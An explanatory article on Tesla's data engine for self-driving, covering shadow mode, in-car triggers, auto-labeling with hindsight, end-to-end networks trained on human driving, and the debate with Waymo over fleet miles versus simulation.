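# Tesla's fleet learning, shadow mode and data engine for self-driving

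## How shadow mode, triggers and auto-labeling work

Tesla improves its driving software with data from cars it has already sold, a practice called fleet learning. The software consists largely of neural networks, which learn from examples rather than hand-written rules. Most training examples need a label, the answer that the network should learn to give. Tesla's engineers call their process for getting these examples the data engine. They deploy a network, find its errors, collect similar cases from customers' cars, label those cases and train the network again.

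Tesla sells the software in two main forms. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, mostly on highways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns, stops at traffic lights and follows a route through a city. Both require a human driver to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong, so they are Level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 4, no human in the car is responsible for the driving, though the vehicle may work only in certain places or weather. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs Level 4 taxis. Electrek (2025) put Waymo's fleet at over 1,000 vehicles in California, Arizona and Texas.

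Self-driving cars sense the road with some mix of cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records light and color in fine detail but does not measure distance. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed from the echo, but it gives only a coarse picture of shape. Lidar is essentially a laser that can measure distances, according to the University of Michigan Library's *Under the Hood*. Most other developers use lidar to build high-definition maps, but Tesla uses neither lidar nor those maps, as Andrej Karpathy explained in a talk covered by CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019). Karpathy led Tesla's computer-vision team from 2017 to 2022. A company that relies on cameras particularly needs labels, because images do not include distances and a network has to learn to infer them.

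Progress in self-driving is hard to judge because most driving is easy. In a 2025 talk, Karpathy described a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in a self-driving car in 2013. The ride was perfect, with no interventions, and Karpathy concluded that self-driving was imminent, but engineers were still working on it twelve years later. One good ride proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mishandles a situation that comes up once in 10,000 hours of driving. A half-hour demonstration has about a one in 20,000 chance of running into it, while a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, run into it about a hundred times a day. Such situations make up the long tail of driving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2019 that a simulator "does not capture the long tail of weird things," according to New Atlas.

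Data has to be selected inside the car because there is too much to upload. NVIDIA, the chip maker, estimated that 50 test cars driving six hours a day generate 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes) of data daily, or about five terabytes per car per hour. Test cars probably record far more than a customer's Tesla does, but even a small fraction of that rate would be too much for a home internet connection.

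### Several meanings of "shadow mode"

Tesla's cars had a reputation for learning before the term "shadow mode" was in use. Fortune (2015) likened them to the Nest thermostat, which adapts to its owner and improves through software updates. The term arrived in October 2016, when Tesla began fitting every new car with eight cameras and a much faster computer. Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* reported at the time that Autopilot would run without taking any action, log the instances in which it would have acted, and compare them with what the human driver did. Tesla planned to use the results to improve the software and to give regulators statistical evidence that it was safer than a person.

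Shadow mode compares the software with the human driver, but a disagreement doesn't show which of them was wrong. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, the software may have been wrong, or the driver may have been looking at a phone. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the car had braked, because the driver was in control.

Tesla gave a wider definition in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International published in February 2018. In shadow mode, features run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls", and Tesla compares them both with the existing Autopilot and with how people drive. Tesla wrote the letter because California requires companies with a testing permit to report how often a human had to take over from the software. It had nothing to report for 2017, because it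 had not tested any car in autonomous mode on the state's public roads that year. It pointed instead to hundreds of thousands of customer cars and "billions of miles of real-world driving data". That phrase doesn't specify how much data the cars sent back, since a feature can run in the background for a thousand miles and send back a video, a single count, or nothing.

Karpathy described a narrower form of shadow mode at Autonomy Day, a presentation to investors on April 22, 2019. Engineers put one network into the fleet, let it make one kind of prediction, and check each prediction against what happens on the road a few seconds later, so nobody has to decide whether the driver or the software had better judgment.

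Musk made a much broader claim on the same stage, saying that "everyone's training the network, all the time", whether Autopilot is on or off. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) took this as confirmation that shadow mode learns about everything just as Autopilot does. Musk's claim is misleading if taken literally. A Tesla Motors Club forum member explained more accurately in *Layman's Explanation of Tesla AI Day* that an individual car is not learning anything. It runs the network that Tesla has installed, and it can upload snapshots of about ten seconds when Tesla requests them. Any mile might supply a training example, though most supply none, and all the training happens on Tesla's servers.

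### The cut-in example

Karpathy's main example at Autonomy Day was the cut-in, in which a car in the next lane moves in front of the Tesla. A good driver anticipates it from small signs, such as a turn signal, a drift toward the line or a slight change of angle. Writing rules for all of these by hand takes a lot of work, so Tesla trained a network to recognize them.

Tesla first requests clips from its fleet that show a neighboring car moving into the Tesla's lane. A clip is a short recording of camera video and other vehicle data. The forum account gives the example of 10,000 clips returned within a few days. Nobody needs to label these by hand, because the end of each clip shows what happened. An engineer or a script goes back to a moment before the other car moved and attaches the label "this car is about to cut in".

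Tesla had applied for a patent on this idea two months before Autonomy Day. *Generating Ground Truth for Machine Learning from Time Series Elements* (Elluswamy, Bauch and colleagues, 2021) describes taking a series of images, working out the truth from the whole series, and pairing that truth with a single image from it. One example is the path of a car in an adjacent lane, to be used for predicting cut-ins. Another is a lane line that disappears around a bend or over the crest of a hill. Over about 30 seconds, the car drives along the line and films each part of it from close by, so the first image can be labeled with road that the camera could not yet see. This helps explain Musk's remark that the network was "predicting paths it can't even see", since drivers had gone round a great many bends and the recordings showed where the road went.

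After training the network on the clips, Tesla sends it to customers' cars in shadow mode. The network predicts cut-ins, but the car does not act on the predictions, and the software checks whether the other car moves over. A false positive is a predicted cut-in that doesn't happen, and a false negative is a cut-in that the network failed to predict. The table illustrates one round, using invented numbers for one million moments with a car in the next lane.

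| | The other car cuts in | The other car stays in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts a cut-in | 8,500 (correct) | 3,000 (false positives) |
| Network predicts no cut-in | 1,500 (false negatives) | 987,000 (correct) |

This network is right 99.55% of the time, but a network that never predicted a cut-in would be right 99% of the time, so its error rates are more informative. It misses 15% of real cut-ins (1,500 of 10,000), and 26% of its warnings are false (3,000 of 11,500). If it controlled the car, it would brake late when it missed a cut-in and brake unnecessarily when it gave a false warning. Engineers can reduce one type of error by changing how readily the network gives a warning, but this increases the other. To reduce both, they generally need a better network, and training on more examples of the hard cases is one way to get it.

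Shadow mode supplies those examples. The cars need to upload only the 4,500 clips in which the network was wrong, less than half a percent of the total, and each clip again contains the correct answer. Tesla adds them to the training set, trains a new network, and deploys it in shadow mode. The cycle repeats until errors are rare enough for the prediction to influence the driving. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reported that the learned cut-in predictor had gone live about three months before the event.

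Cut-ins suit this method unusually well because the other driver's decision mostly does not depend on what the Tesla does. The method is less suited to decisions about whether to brake or pull out into traffic, because each action changes what everybody else does next. Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's vice president of AI, said in *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), a technical presentation by the company's engineers, that when the data depends on the car's own actions, simulation is "pretty much the only way to get it reliably". Tesla was by then rebuilding real failures as simulated scenes, so engineers could see what happened if a later version of Autopilot acted differently.

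### How a trigger finds rare cases

A trigger is a rule or small detector in the car that determines when to save a recording for upload. In the cut-in example, the trigger is a failed prediction. But engineers often want more pictures of something the network recognizes poorly.

Karpathy's example from 2020 was a stop sign half hidden by leaves. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a short piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the steps. Engineers saw that Autopilot had trouble with such signs, partly because the boxes it drew around them flickered. They used the images they already had to train a detector for partly hidden stop signs, then sent it to the fleet with an instruction to return similar images. Tens of thousands came back, and the team used them to improve the main network.

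A detector can be too inaccurate for driving and still be useful for collecting images of hidden stop signs. Even one that is wrong half the time is adequate for this purpose, because people or software check the images before training.

The trigger also has to use little computing power, because the car's computer is already busy. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes a way to do this. The network that helps to drive the car has already turned each image into intermediate features, which are numbers that summarize edges, shapes and textures. The trigger uses those numbers, for instance from the network's second-to-last layer, instead of processing the image from scratch. It can then be very small, and a hundred or a thousand examples may be enough to train it. It scores each image, and the car keeps the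 recording if the score passes a threshold.

Further conditions limit the number of recordings. A car might save at most one every 30 minutes, or save one only in a certain place or shortly after the driver has switched off an automated feature. Along with the images, it can send the time of day, type of road, speed, steering angle and braking. Tesla can send out a new trigger without changing the core driving software, and the patent's example is a cobblestone detector that begins gathering images within minutes. A patent is weak evidence of what a company actually does, but this outline agrees with the stop-sign story.

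Triggers are limited because they depend on some sign of trouble or on someone's idea of what to look for. A flickering box can set off a trigger, but an object that the network misses in every frame, without surprising the driver, sets off nothing. A high threshold brings back near copies of the examples the engineers started with, while a low one brings back a lot of useless data.

### The 2021 camera-only dataset

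The best-documented run of the data engine dates from the first half of 2021, when Tesla wanted to stop using radar and get distance and speed from cameras alone. Karpathy described it that June at the computer vision conference CVPR. The team had written 221 triggers for situations in which the cameras might struggle. It trained a first network and ran it in shadow mode in customers' cars, alongside the older system, which was still in use. It collected clips when triggers fired, labeled them, corrected the training set and trained the network again. The team repeated this loop seven times. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the final dataset contained one million 10-second videos and six billion labeled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes.

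Each clip averages about 1.5 gigabytes and 6,000 labels, presumably with a new label for each object in every frame. Together the clips last about 2,800 hours, as much as one person would drive in seven or eight years at an hour a day. Tesla chose them, over seven rounds, from the driving of a very large fleet. That selection must matter more than the dataset's raw size, which is slightly smaller than one day's output from NVIDIA's 50 test cars.

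Two months later, at AI Day in August, Tesla's engineers gave larger totals of 2.5 million clips and over ten billion labels for the same effort to remove radar, with about 200 conditions. These totals may include later rounds or simulated scenes. Both sets of figures have the same order of magnitude, but they probably shouldn't be relied on for more than that.

### Why offline labels can be better than the car's own

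Six billion labels are far more than people can draw. When Karpathy joined, an outside firm did much of the labeling, and he found it slow and the quality "not amazing". Tesla brought the work in-house and built a staff of more than 1,000 labelers. At first they drew outlines on single images. Later they labeled a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, so that one mark on a curb carried over to every camera image that showed it. This was much faster but still not fast enough. Karpathy thought that people are good at saying what things are and computers are good at geometry and tracking, so they should divide the work that way.

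In auto-labeling, large models on Tesla's servers process a whole clip. At AI Day, Tesla said a clip could last 45 seconds to a minute, include video, GPS and motion data, and come from an engineering car or a customer's. Several networks first estimate what each pixel shows, how far away it is and which points match from frame to frame. Other algorithms then combine these estimates into a final set of labels, which Tesla uses to train the smaller network that will run in the car.

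A network on Tesla's servers can usefully teach the car's network from the same camera footage partly because it has more computing time. The car's network runs on a fixed chip and has to keep up with about 36 frames a second from the cameras, whereas the servers can spend as long on a clip as Tesla is willing to pay for.

Hindsight probably matters more. Elluswamy called it a way to "basically cheat". To judge how fast another vehicle is moving at a given moment, the car can use only the frames up to that moment, while the server can also use the frames that came afterwards. Suppose a vehicle is braking at 5 meters per second squared. An estimate of its speed based on the distance it covered in the last half second is too high by 1.25 meters per second, because the vehicle was going faster at the start of that interval. An estimate based on the distance from a half second before to a half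 second after is exact. Tesla's models do not use this formula, but they benefit from later frames in the same way. Hindsight also helps with things that pass out of view. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and comes out on the far side, the server can connect the two sightings into one continuous track and label the pedestrian as present throughout. The car's network then learns to infer that a hidden pedestrian is still there from the frames before the pedestrian disappeared.

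The servers can also combine several trips through one place. At AI Day, Elluswamy showed a junction that Tesla had reconstructed from 16 trips. A network takes a position (x, y) on the ground and returns the height z and whether the point is a curb, a lane line or open road. The software projects these points into all eight camera views from every trip and adjusts the network until the points match the images. A stretch of road that was dark or blocked by a truck on one trip may be clearly visible on another. People can then clean up the result, though Elluswamy described that step as optional. Tesla uses the reconstruction to label the clips and does not maintain it as a map.

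By the time of Elluswamy's *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023), Tesla was reconstructing places in this way from millions of clips around the world. Other offline networks turned the reconstructed roads into lane lines that the car's planning software could use. They also labeled traffic lights, including their shape, color and relevance to the car's lane, without human input.

While Tesla was removing radar, its network lost track of the vehicle ahead when snow falling from a truck blocked the view. Engineers requested similar clips from the fleet, and the auto-labeler labeled 10,000 of them within a week, which Elluswamy said would have taken human labelers several months. After retraining, the network kept the hidden vehicle in memory.

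In a crowd of hundreds of pedestrians, the auto-labeler can confuse one person with another and get their speeds wrong. Tesla turned to simulation for such scenes because the correct labels are already known there. Systematic mistakes are more worrying than occasional ones. If the large model always misjudges a certain kind of trailer, the car's network will learn the same mistake from every clip of that trailer, and human checkers will catch it only if they happen to look at those clips.

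This describes the data engine up to about 2023. Tesla has since moved to end-to-end networks, which turn camera video directly into driving commands. The labels for these networks are mainly what human drivers did with the wheel and pedals, rather than boxes around cars or the positions of lane lines.

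## Tesla's case for the customer fleet and Waymo's answer

Dangerous moments on the road are so rare that a developer can drive for years and record only a handful. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University called this the "curse of rarity" in *Nature Communications* in 2024. A network learns by averaging small corrections over many examples. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a random sample of a million moments might contain three of them or none, so what the network learns about danger depends mostly on chance. The problem gets worse as the software improves, because its remaining failures are further apart. On this view, a test fleet of a few hundred cars won't see enough dangerous events to learn from. Tesla had delivered 10.2 million vehicles by the end of September 2026, according to Lambert's *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the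 way Musk’s pay package wants* (2026).

### How often each fleet meets a rare event

Tesla customers drove about 28.8 million miles a day on FSD in spring 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026), so they would have met an event that happens once in 10 million miles about three times a day. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* put the daily rate at about 35 million miles in August, which is consistent with the rise in Tesla's running total from 10.1 billion miles in early May to 14 billion on August 27. Waymo adds 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

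A trigger can also fire while a customer is driving manually. Tesla says its customers manually drive over 30 billion miles a year in the United States alone.

| | Miles per day | An event once in 10 million miles | An event once in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised), August 2026 | 35 million | 3.5 times a day | every 29 days |
| Teslas driven by hand, US only | 82 million | 8 times a day | every 12 days |
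| Waymo, driverless | 0.55 million | every 18 days | every 5 years |

Suppose a network needs 1,000 examples (an invented number) of the more common event to handle it well. Tesla's fleet would encounter that many in about nine months of FSD driving or four months of manual driving, and Waymo's fleet would take 50 years. A car records an encounter only if a trigger fires, but Tesla would still collect the examples much sooner even if many encounters went unrecorded.

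Tesla's FSD mileage figures are somewhat doubtful. According to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 9 Billion Miles*, Tesla's public tracker showed 14.4 million miles a day early in 2026 and exactly double that in April, after Tesla updated it. Active subscriptions rose only from 1.10 million to 1.28 million between the end of December and the end of March. At those rates, the average subscriber would have gone from 13 miles a day to more than 22, so part of the jump was probably a change in the counting. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting requests for exemptions from vehicle rules, gives "nearly 2 billion miles" for all of 2025, or 5.5 million a day, though that figure may cover only some of the fleet. Even if the August rate is twice the true one, FSD still covers about 30 times as many miles as Waymo.

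### Human driving as the label

An end-to-end network learns from recordings of people driving. Given the video up to some moment, it predicts what the driver did next with the wheel and pedals. The recording already contains the answer, as it did with the cut-in clips. Training uses the difference between the prediction and the driver's action to adjust the whole network, from the control outputs back to the pixel inputs.

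Labels then take almost no work to produce, and the work shifts to choosing whom to copy. A network that copies everybody will learn to roll through stop signs and follow too closely. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson described Tesla employees in Buffalo grading clips of customers' driving, who were told to pick out what a top-rated Uber driver would do. Boxes around cars and marked lane lines are still useful because Tesla can train the same network to also output them, and engineers can check those outputs when the car does something odd.

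Elluswamy's main argument for the change is that nobody can write down what good driving is. He gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. A car should normally avoid both deep water and the oncoming lane, but which rule gives way depends on how far ahead the road is visible and whether anything is coming. A programmer would have to assign a weight to each of these and would then find that the weights are wrong on the next road. Human drivers make such choices thousands of times a day. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that "by training on human data, the robots learn values" that match those of people. People also value getting home quickly, so the values learned depend heavily on which driving data is selected for training.

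### Elluswamy's talks of 2025 and 2026

The fullest public account of the new system is Elluswamy's October workshop talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). Its central claim is that 30 seconds of history from eight five-megapixel cameras comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its input. The network's output is about two tokens, the next steering and acceleration.

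At 36 frames a second, those cameras produce about 43 billion pixels in 30 seconds, so two billion tokens means roughly 20 pixels per token. Image networks commonly use patches of about 250 pixels, which would give about 170 million tokens. Elluswamy later called the two billion figure an illustration, not the exact configuration. At either size, a network has so many inputs that it can easily find patterns that fit the training clips but have nothing to do with driving. If tree branches were swaying in most of the clips where people braked, the network might learn to brake for branches. It would unlearn this only from clips in which branches sway and nobody brakes, so the training data needs variety more than repetition.

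Elluswamy said the fleet supplies that variety, with 500 years of driving every day. That is 4.4 million hours, or about half an hour for each of the 8.5 million vehicles Tesla had delivered by then, which is plausible. It is far more than Tesla can store, so the cars select clips using the triggers and shadow-mode comparisons that Tesla has used since 2019.

To show the benefit, Elluswamy played a clip of a car ahead that spins, hits a barrier and bounces back toward the Tesla's lane. FSD commands braking of about 4 meters per second squared before the other car touches the barrier. He said this requires a great deal of data on rare cases. One well-chosen clip can't establish that, though, and Tesla has not shown how a network trained on a tenth of the data behaves in the same scene.

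According to the talk, a network can look "amazing" in open-loop tests, which compare its outputs with recorded human driving, and still drive badly. Tesla therefore trained a second network as a simulator. The driving network takes in video and produces an action, while the simulator takes in past video and an action and produces the next frames for all eight cameras. Running the two in a loop means that the driving network's actions affect what it sees next. The simulator can learn from ordinary or even bad driving, because it also has to predict the results of bad actions.

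Elluswamy's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a February talk, added an example in which FSD passed too close to a person walking a dog and the driver intervened. Tesla rebuilt the scene in its simulator and ran a newer network through it, which gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also alter an uneventful highway clip so that a neighboring car swerves across the lane. Elluswamy said this tests cases the fleet may not have encountered.

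In June, in a talk of the same title, Elluswamy said that Tesla trains the simulator on the same dataset as the driving network and can use the simulator for reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. Sharing the dataset saves money but may leave the simulator and the driving network with the same gaps. If the fleet has never recorded a mattress sliding off a roof rack, for example, the simulator has to generate that motion without a recorded example and may get it wrong.

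In the June talk, Elluswamy also said that Tesla trained the first version it released in China on "literally zero China data", and he showed it backing up along a mountain road there to let another car pass. This is good evidence that the network generalizes, though Tesla picked the clips and a human was supervising. It also weakens the simplest form of the fleet argument, because if a network can handle a new country without any examples from it, additional miles of familiar driving must at some point be worth little.

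### Waymo's "false summit"

Waymo responded to this argument in August 2026 without naming Tesla. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, calls improving a driver-assistance system until it is fully autonomous "a false summit", a lower peak that looks like the top from below. Thirumalai wrote that a system matures only when it is "solely responsible for the driving task", because driverless operation reveals situations that a human supervisor or a simulation would hide.

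In December 2025, for example, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many cars did this at once that the requests piled up and cars stood still at junctions. A person supervising FSD would have pressed the accelerator, and the recording would have shown an uneventful crossing.

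If only driverless miles count, the comparison reverses. Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles on July 22, 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and one million on September 3 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). At that summer's pace of about 14,000 miles a day, Tesla's driverless cars would encounter the once-in-10-million-miles event every two years. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving. If they were all driverless, Tesla's cars drove the last nine million in three months, at seven times the summer's pace.

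Waymo addresses the rarity problem with simulation. Thirumalai distinguishes replaying a recording, where the surrounding traffic ignores what the car does, from closed-loop simulation, where other road users react. Waymo has run tens of billions of miles in simulation. A second AI system, the Critic, searches simulated and real driving for bad behavior so engineers can focus on the hardest cases.

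Liu's work supports Waymo's case more than Tesla's. In *Nature* in 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues cut the uneventful stretches out of their simulations and trained the surrounding traffic to do dangerous things at critical moments. They then corrected the results for how unlikely each maneuver was. This method measured a car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. The curse of rarity is a reason to concentrate dangerous events, and a huge fleet is only one way to do that.

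Simulation works best for known dangers in new combinations, such as a cut-in at a higher speed or in rain. It is much weaker on situations nobody has thought of or recorded, which is where a large fleet should help most. Tesla now runs closed-loop simulations too, so the remaining disagreement is over which real-world miles to use in them.

Thirumalai's post gives no count of the failures Waymo found only after removing the driver, so its most important claim rests on Waymo's authority. Waymo also has an interest in the answer, because the standards it recommends favor its own head start, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* pointed out. Waymo tested with safety drivers for years before removing them, so it must have learned a good deal from supervised miles.

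### Why small errors compound

A technical problem lies behind the dispute. A network that copies human drivers learns what to do in the positions those drivers get into. Skilled drivers are rarely half a meter off center and pointing at the curb, so the training data has few examples of that position. When the network makes a small steering error, the car ends up in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the network's next prediction is a little worse, and the car may drift further.

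In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how badly a network's mistakes can compound. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar positions, and a drive has T steps. If it recovers at once from every mistake, the expected number of mistakes is εT. If it never recovers, each mistake spoils all the remaining steps, and the expected total is about εT²/2. A one-minute drive at ten decisions a second has 600 steps. With one error in 10,000 steps, that gives 0.06 mistakes if the network always recovers and 18 if it never does. Real driving is far from this worst case, since human drivers wander and correct themselves too, but the calculation explains why open-loop scores are misleading. An open-loop test returns the car to the human's path after every step, so errors can't build up.

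In 2018, Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a network called ChauffeurNet on 30 million examples of human driving, and found that copying those examples was not enough to handle complex situations. They improved the network by adding examples in which the car was shifted off its path and then returned to it, and by penalizing collisions. More recordings of good driving would have supplied few such examples, because good drivers seldom need to recover from mistakes.

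### Do takeovers solve the problem?

Tesla's best reply is that FSD is driving until the customer takes over, so the recording shows a person recovering from a situation that the software's own mistakes created. Ordinary human driving lacks such examples.

There is good theory behind this. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a method called DAgger, in which the network drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and engineers retrain it on those answers. Under the paper's assumptions, mistakes then grow in proportion to T, the number of time steps, instead of T². Tesla has more than a million paying customers doing something similar. In August Tesla said FSD drove over 25,000 miles between driver interventions, according to Basenor. At 35 million miles a day, that would mean about 1,400 takeovers daily, or half a million a year. The true number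 is probably higher, because drivers also take over when they are impatient or want a different parking space.

A customer's takeover gives less information than an expert's corrections in DAgger. The expert corrects every step, whereas the customer's correction begins only when the customer grabs the wheel. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 20 meters if the driver takes a second and a half to react after the software goes wrong, and the recording doesn't show how the car should have driven those 20 meters. Tesla has to work that out afterwards or leave them out of the training data.

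The takeover also prevents Tesla from seeing what would have happened without it. FSD might have been about to hit the pedestrian, or about to move over by itself. If Tesla treated every takeover as a correction in training, the network would learn to be as nervous as the most nervous customers. Tesla's simulator can continue the scene without the driver's intervention, which is an improvement on the shadow mode of 2016, but the result is only as good as its prediction of the pedestrian's movements.

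Some errors never produce a takeover. A driver may not notice that the car has passed a faded school-zone sign too fast. Drivers also switch FSD off before a junction they don't trust, so the hardest places are underrepresented in the data. And a takeover can't show how a car with nobody at the wheel should recover when it runs into trouble, as in the San Francisco power failure.

Takeovers probably deal with much of the drift problem in ordinary driving, where mistakes are visible and a person can correct them in time. They do less for the failures Thirumalai has in mind. Tesla's rollout is consistent with this. The company started its Austin robotaxi service with safety monitors in the cars, removed them in early 2026, and has been adding driverless service city by city rather than enabling it for every customer.

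### Other companies' fleets

Waymo also has a data engine, which Thirumalai calls a "data flywheel", with nearly the same steps as Tesla's. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can collect recordings at a depot instead of through a customer's home internet connection. It can therefore keep far more data from each mile, so the gap in useful data is smaller than the gap in miles.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips to many carmakers, has technology in well over 100 million vehicles. Many of them send back data for its maps, but only about 10 kilobytes per kilometer, mostly the positions of lanes and signs and the paths that drivers take. One ten-second clip in Tesla's 2021 dataset takes up as much space as Mobileye's data from 150,000 kilometers of driving. Mobileye's data shows how people drive on a given road, but a network can't learn from it how to steer from video.

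Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, takes an approach closer to Tesla's. At an event in December 2025 it described an end-to-end driving model that it trains on data from customers' cars. It also plans to add lidar to its cars, so fleet learning does not require a camera-only car. Rivian had delivered fewer than 200,000 vehicles by then, about a fiftieth of Tesla's total. If its customers drive as much as Tesla's, they cover roughly 2.5 million miles a day and encounter the event that occurs once in 10 million miles every four days, far less often than Tesla's fleet but more than four times as often as Waymo's.

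## How much fleet data is used and how much more data helps

Tesla's legal documents describe a much smaller flow of video from its cars than Musk's 2019 remark that "everyone's training the network, all the time" suggests. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, which covers owners' rights to their data in the European Union, gives the size of a Fleet Learning clip as "several MBs" and says that the company collects such clips "only in limited scenarios".

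According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the cars don't record continuously for the company and can send it only two kinds of video. After a collision or an airbag deployment, a car sends a clip of up to 30 seconds with its identification number. Fleet Learning clips are also up to 30 seconds long, but the owner must first agree to share data, and Tesla says it does not link the clips to the owner or the car. Tesla does not publish what share of owners agree.

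Several megabytes is surprisingly little. The clips in the 2021 dataset averaged about 1.5 gigabytes, a few hundred times as much, and 30 seconds of video from eight cameras would be barely legible at five megabytes. The disclosure probably refers to shorter clips, single cameras or heavily compressed video, while the 2021 figure may include files that Tesla added on its servers. If the driving network takes in 30 seconds of history, as Elluswamy described, a clip at the 30-second limit can hold that history but not what the driver did next.

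Tesla can get longer recordings from its own fleet of test vehicles. These vehicles have cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors, and they send their recordings to Tesla's servers, according to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023). Some of the training data therefore probably comes from paid drivers, though Tesla has not said how much.

Removing names from clips does not make them fully anonymous. A car's uploads carry a random ID that can persist for weeks, according to The Drive's *You Should Be Worried About Tesla's Trove of Private Vehicle Data*, so someone could in principle link them. Consent is also incomplete, because people filmed in the street have not agreed to share anything. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared customers' videos in private chats, including one of a car hitting a child. *The bombshell report that Tesla employees had access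 to cars' video recordings* (Robison, 2023) recounts that some employees saw no ethical problem because the owners had agreed to share data.

### What green found in the cars

The best outside evidence on uploads comes from a hacker who goes by green, verygreen or greentheonly and recovers data from the computers of damaged Teslas. A policy change in May 2017 allowed Tesla to gather video from customers' newer cars, as Electrek's *Tesla has opened the floodgates of Autopilot data gathering* reported at the time. Shadow mode had been public for about seven months by then. Later that year, several owners noticed a further rise in uploads, according to Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort*, and green found that the software in the cars could recognize construction zones.

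By 2019 green had reported over 900 numbered collection campaigns. In each campaign, Tesla sends cars a set of triggers for a limited time. One early campaign collected snapshots of uphill and downhill slopes and expired after 23 hours. If Tesla numbered its campaigns consecutively from May 2017, it was starting roughly one a day, but that rate doesn't show how many clips each campaign returned. Armstrong's *Tesla Applies Autopilot-Style Feedback to Other Systems With Dynamic Triggers*, which also relies on green, reports that Tesla later extended the method to other systems in the car.

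Green also reportedly found that Tesla sets its triggers to send back only a small share of the matches. The evidence for this is weaker because it is secondhand. A forum member, EVNow, linked to one of green's tweets and wrote that triggers return data "at such low rates", without giving a number. EVNow concluded that Tesla already had plenty of cars for the rare cases it was working on, and that the time went into training and validating each new version. EVNow expected more cars to help much later, when Tesla was trying to fix the last few failures.

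One would expect a sensible engineer to choose a low upload rate. If a trigger for cobblestones fires once per hour of driving in a million cars, and each car drives for half an hour a day, there are 500,000 matches daily. An engineer who wants 10,000 clips can get them in a day by uploading 2% of the matches.

Green's work also mattered in a lawsuit over a Florida crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked vehicle, killing one person and injuring another. Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find the data from the crash. According to Trisha Thadani and Faiz Siddiqui of the *Washington Post*, quoted by FlowingData, the plaintiffs' lawyers brought green a copy of the data from the car's Autopilot computer. Within minutes, green found the key data, which was marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the crash snapshot moments after the collision. In 2025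 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

The case doesn't show how much Fleet Learning video Tesla collects, because a crash snapshot is a safety recording. But Tesla had received a clip that it later said it could not find, so even a full count of uploads would give only an upper limit on what reaches the training set.

### Is Tesla wasting most of its data?

Henry Liu, who studies rare events on the road, has said that no public information shows whether Tesla makes full use of its fleet. Matthew Weed of Luminar, which makes lidar and has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of cameras, has argued that triggers miss failures nobody thought to look for.

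Tesla discards nearly all of its fleet's driving data. The 2021 dataset contained 2,800 hours of clips, about 0.06% of the 4.4 million hours that Tesla's customers drove each day in 2025. The current training set is probably much larger, but its size is not public. If a million suitable cars each drove for half an hour a day in the first half of 2021, they drove about 90 million hours in total, and the dataset contained about 0.003% of that.

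Tesla replies that most driving is repetitive and that the aim is to select the useful data. It could hardly keep everything, because at the data rate of the 2021 clips, one day of the fleet's driving would fill 2.4 exabytes (2.4 million terabytes), nearly 1,600 times as much as that dataset.

Weed's objection is harder to answer. Tesla could upload random clips to catch failures that set off no trigger, but 10,000 10-second clips a day contain only about 28 hours of driving. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 hours would appear in them about once a year, and someone would still have to notice it.

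### What ten times as much data buys

Researchers have found that a network's error usually falls with more data in a regular way, which they describe with a formula called a scaling law:

error = floor + A × N^(−a)

N is the amount of training data, and researchers fit A and a to their results. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it depends partly on what the sensors capture and what the network can represent. The exponent a determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as N grows.

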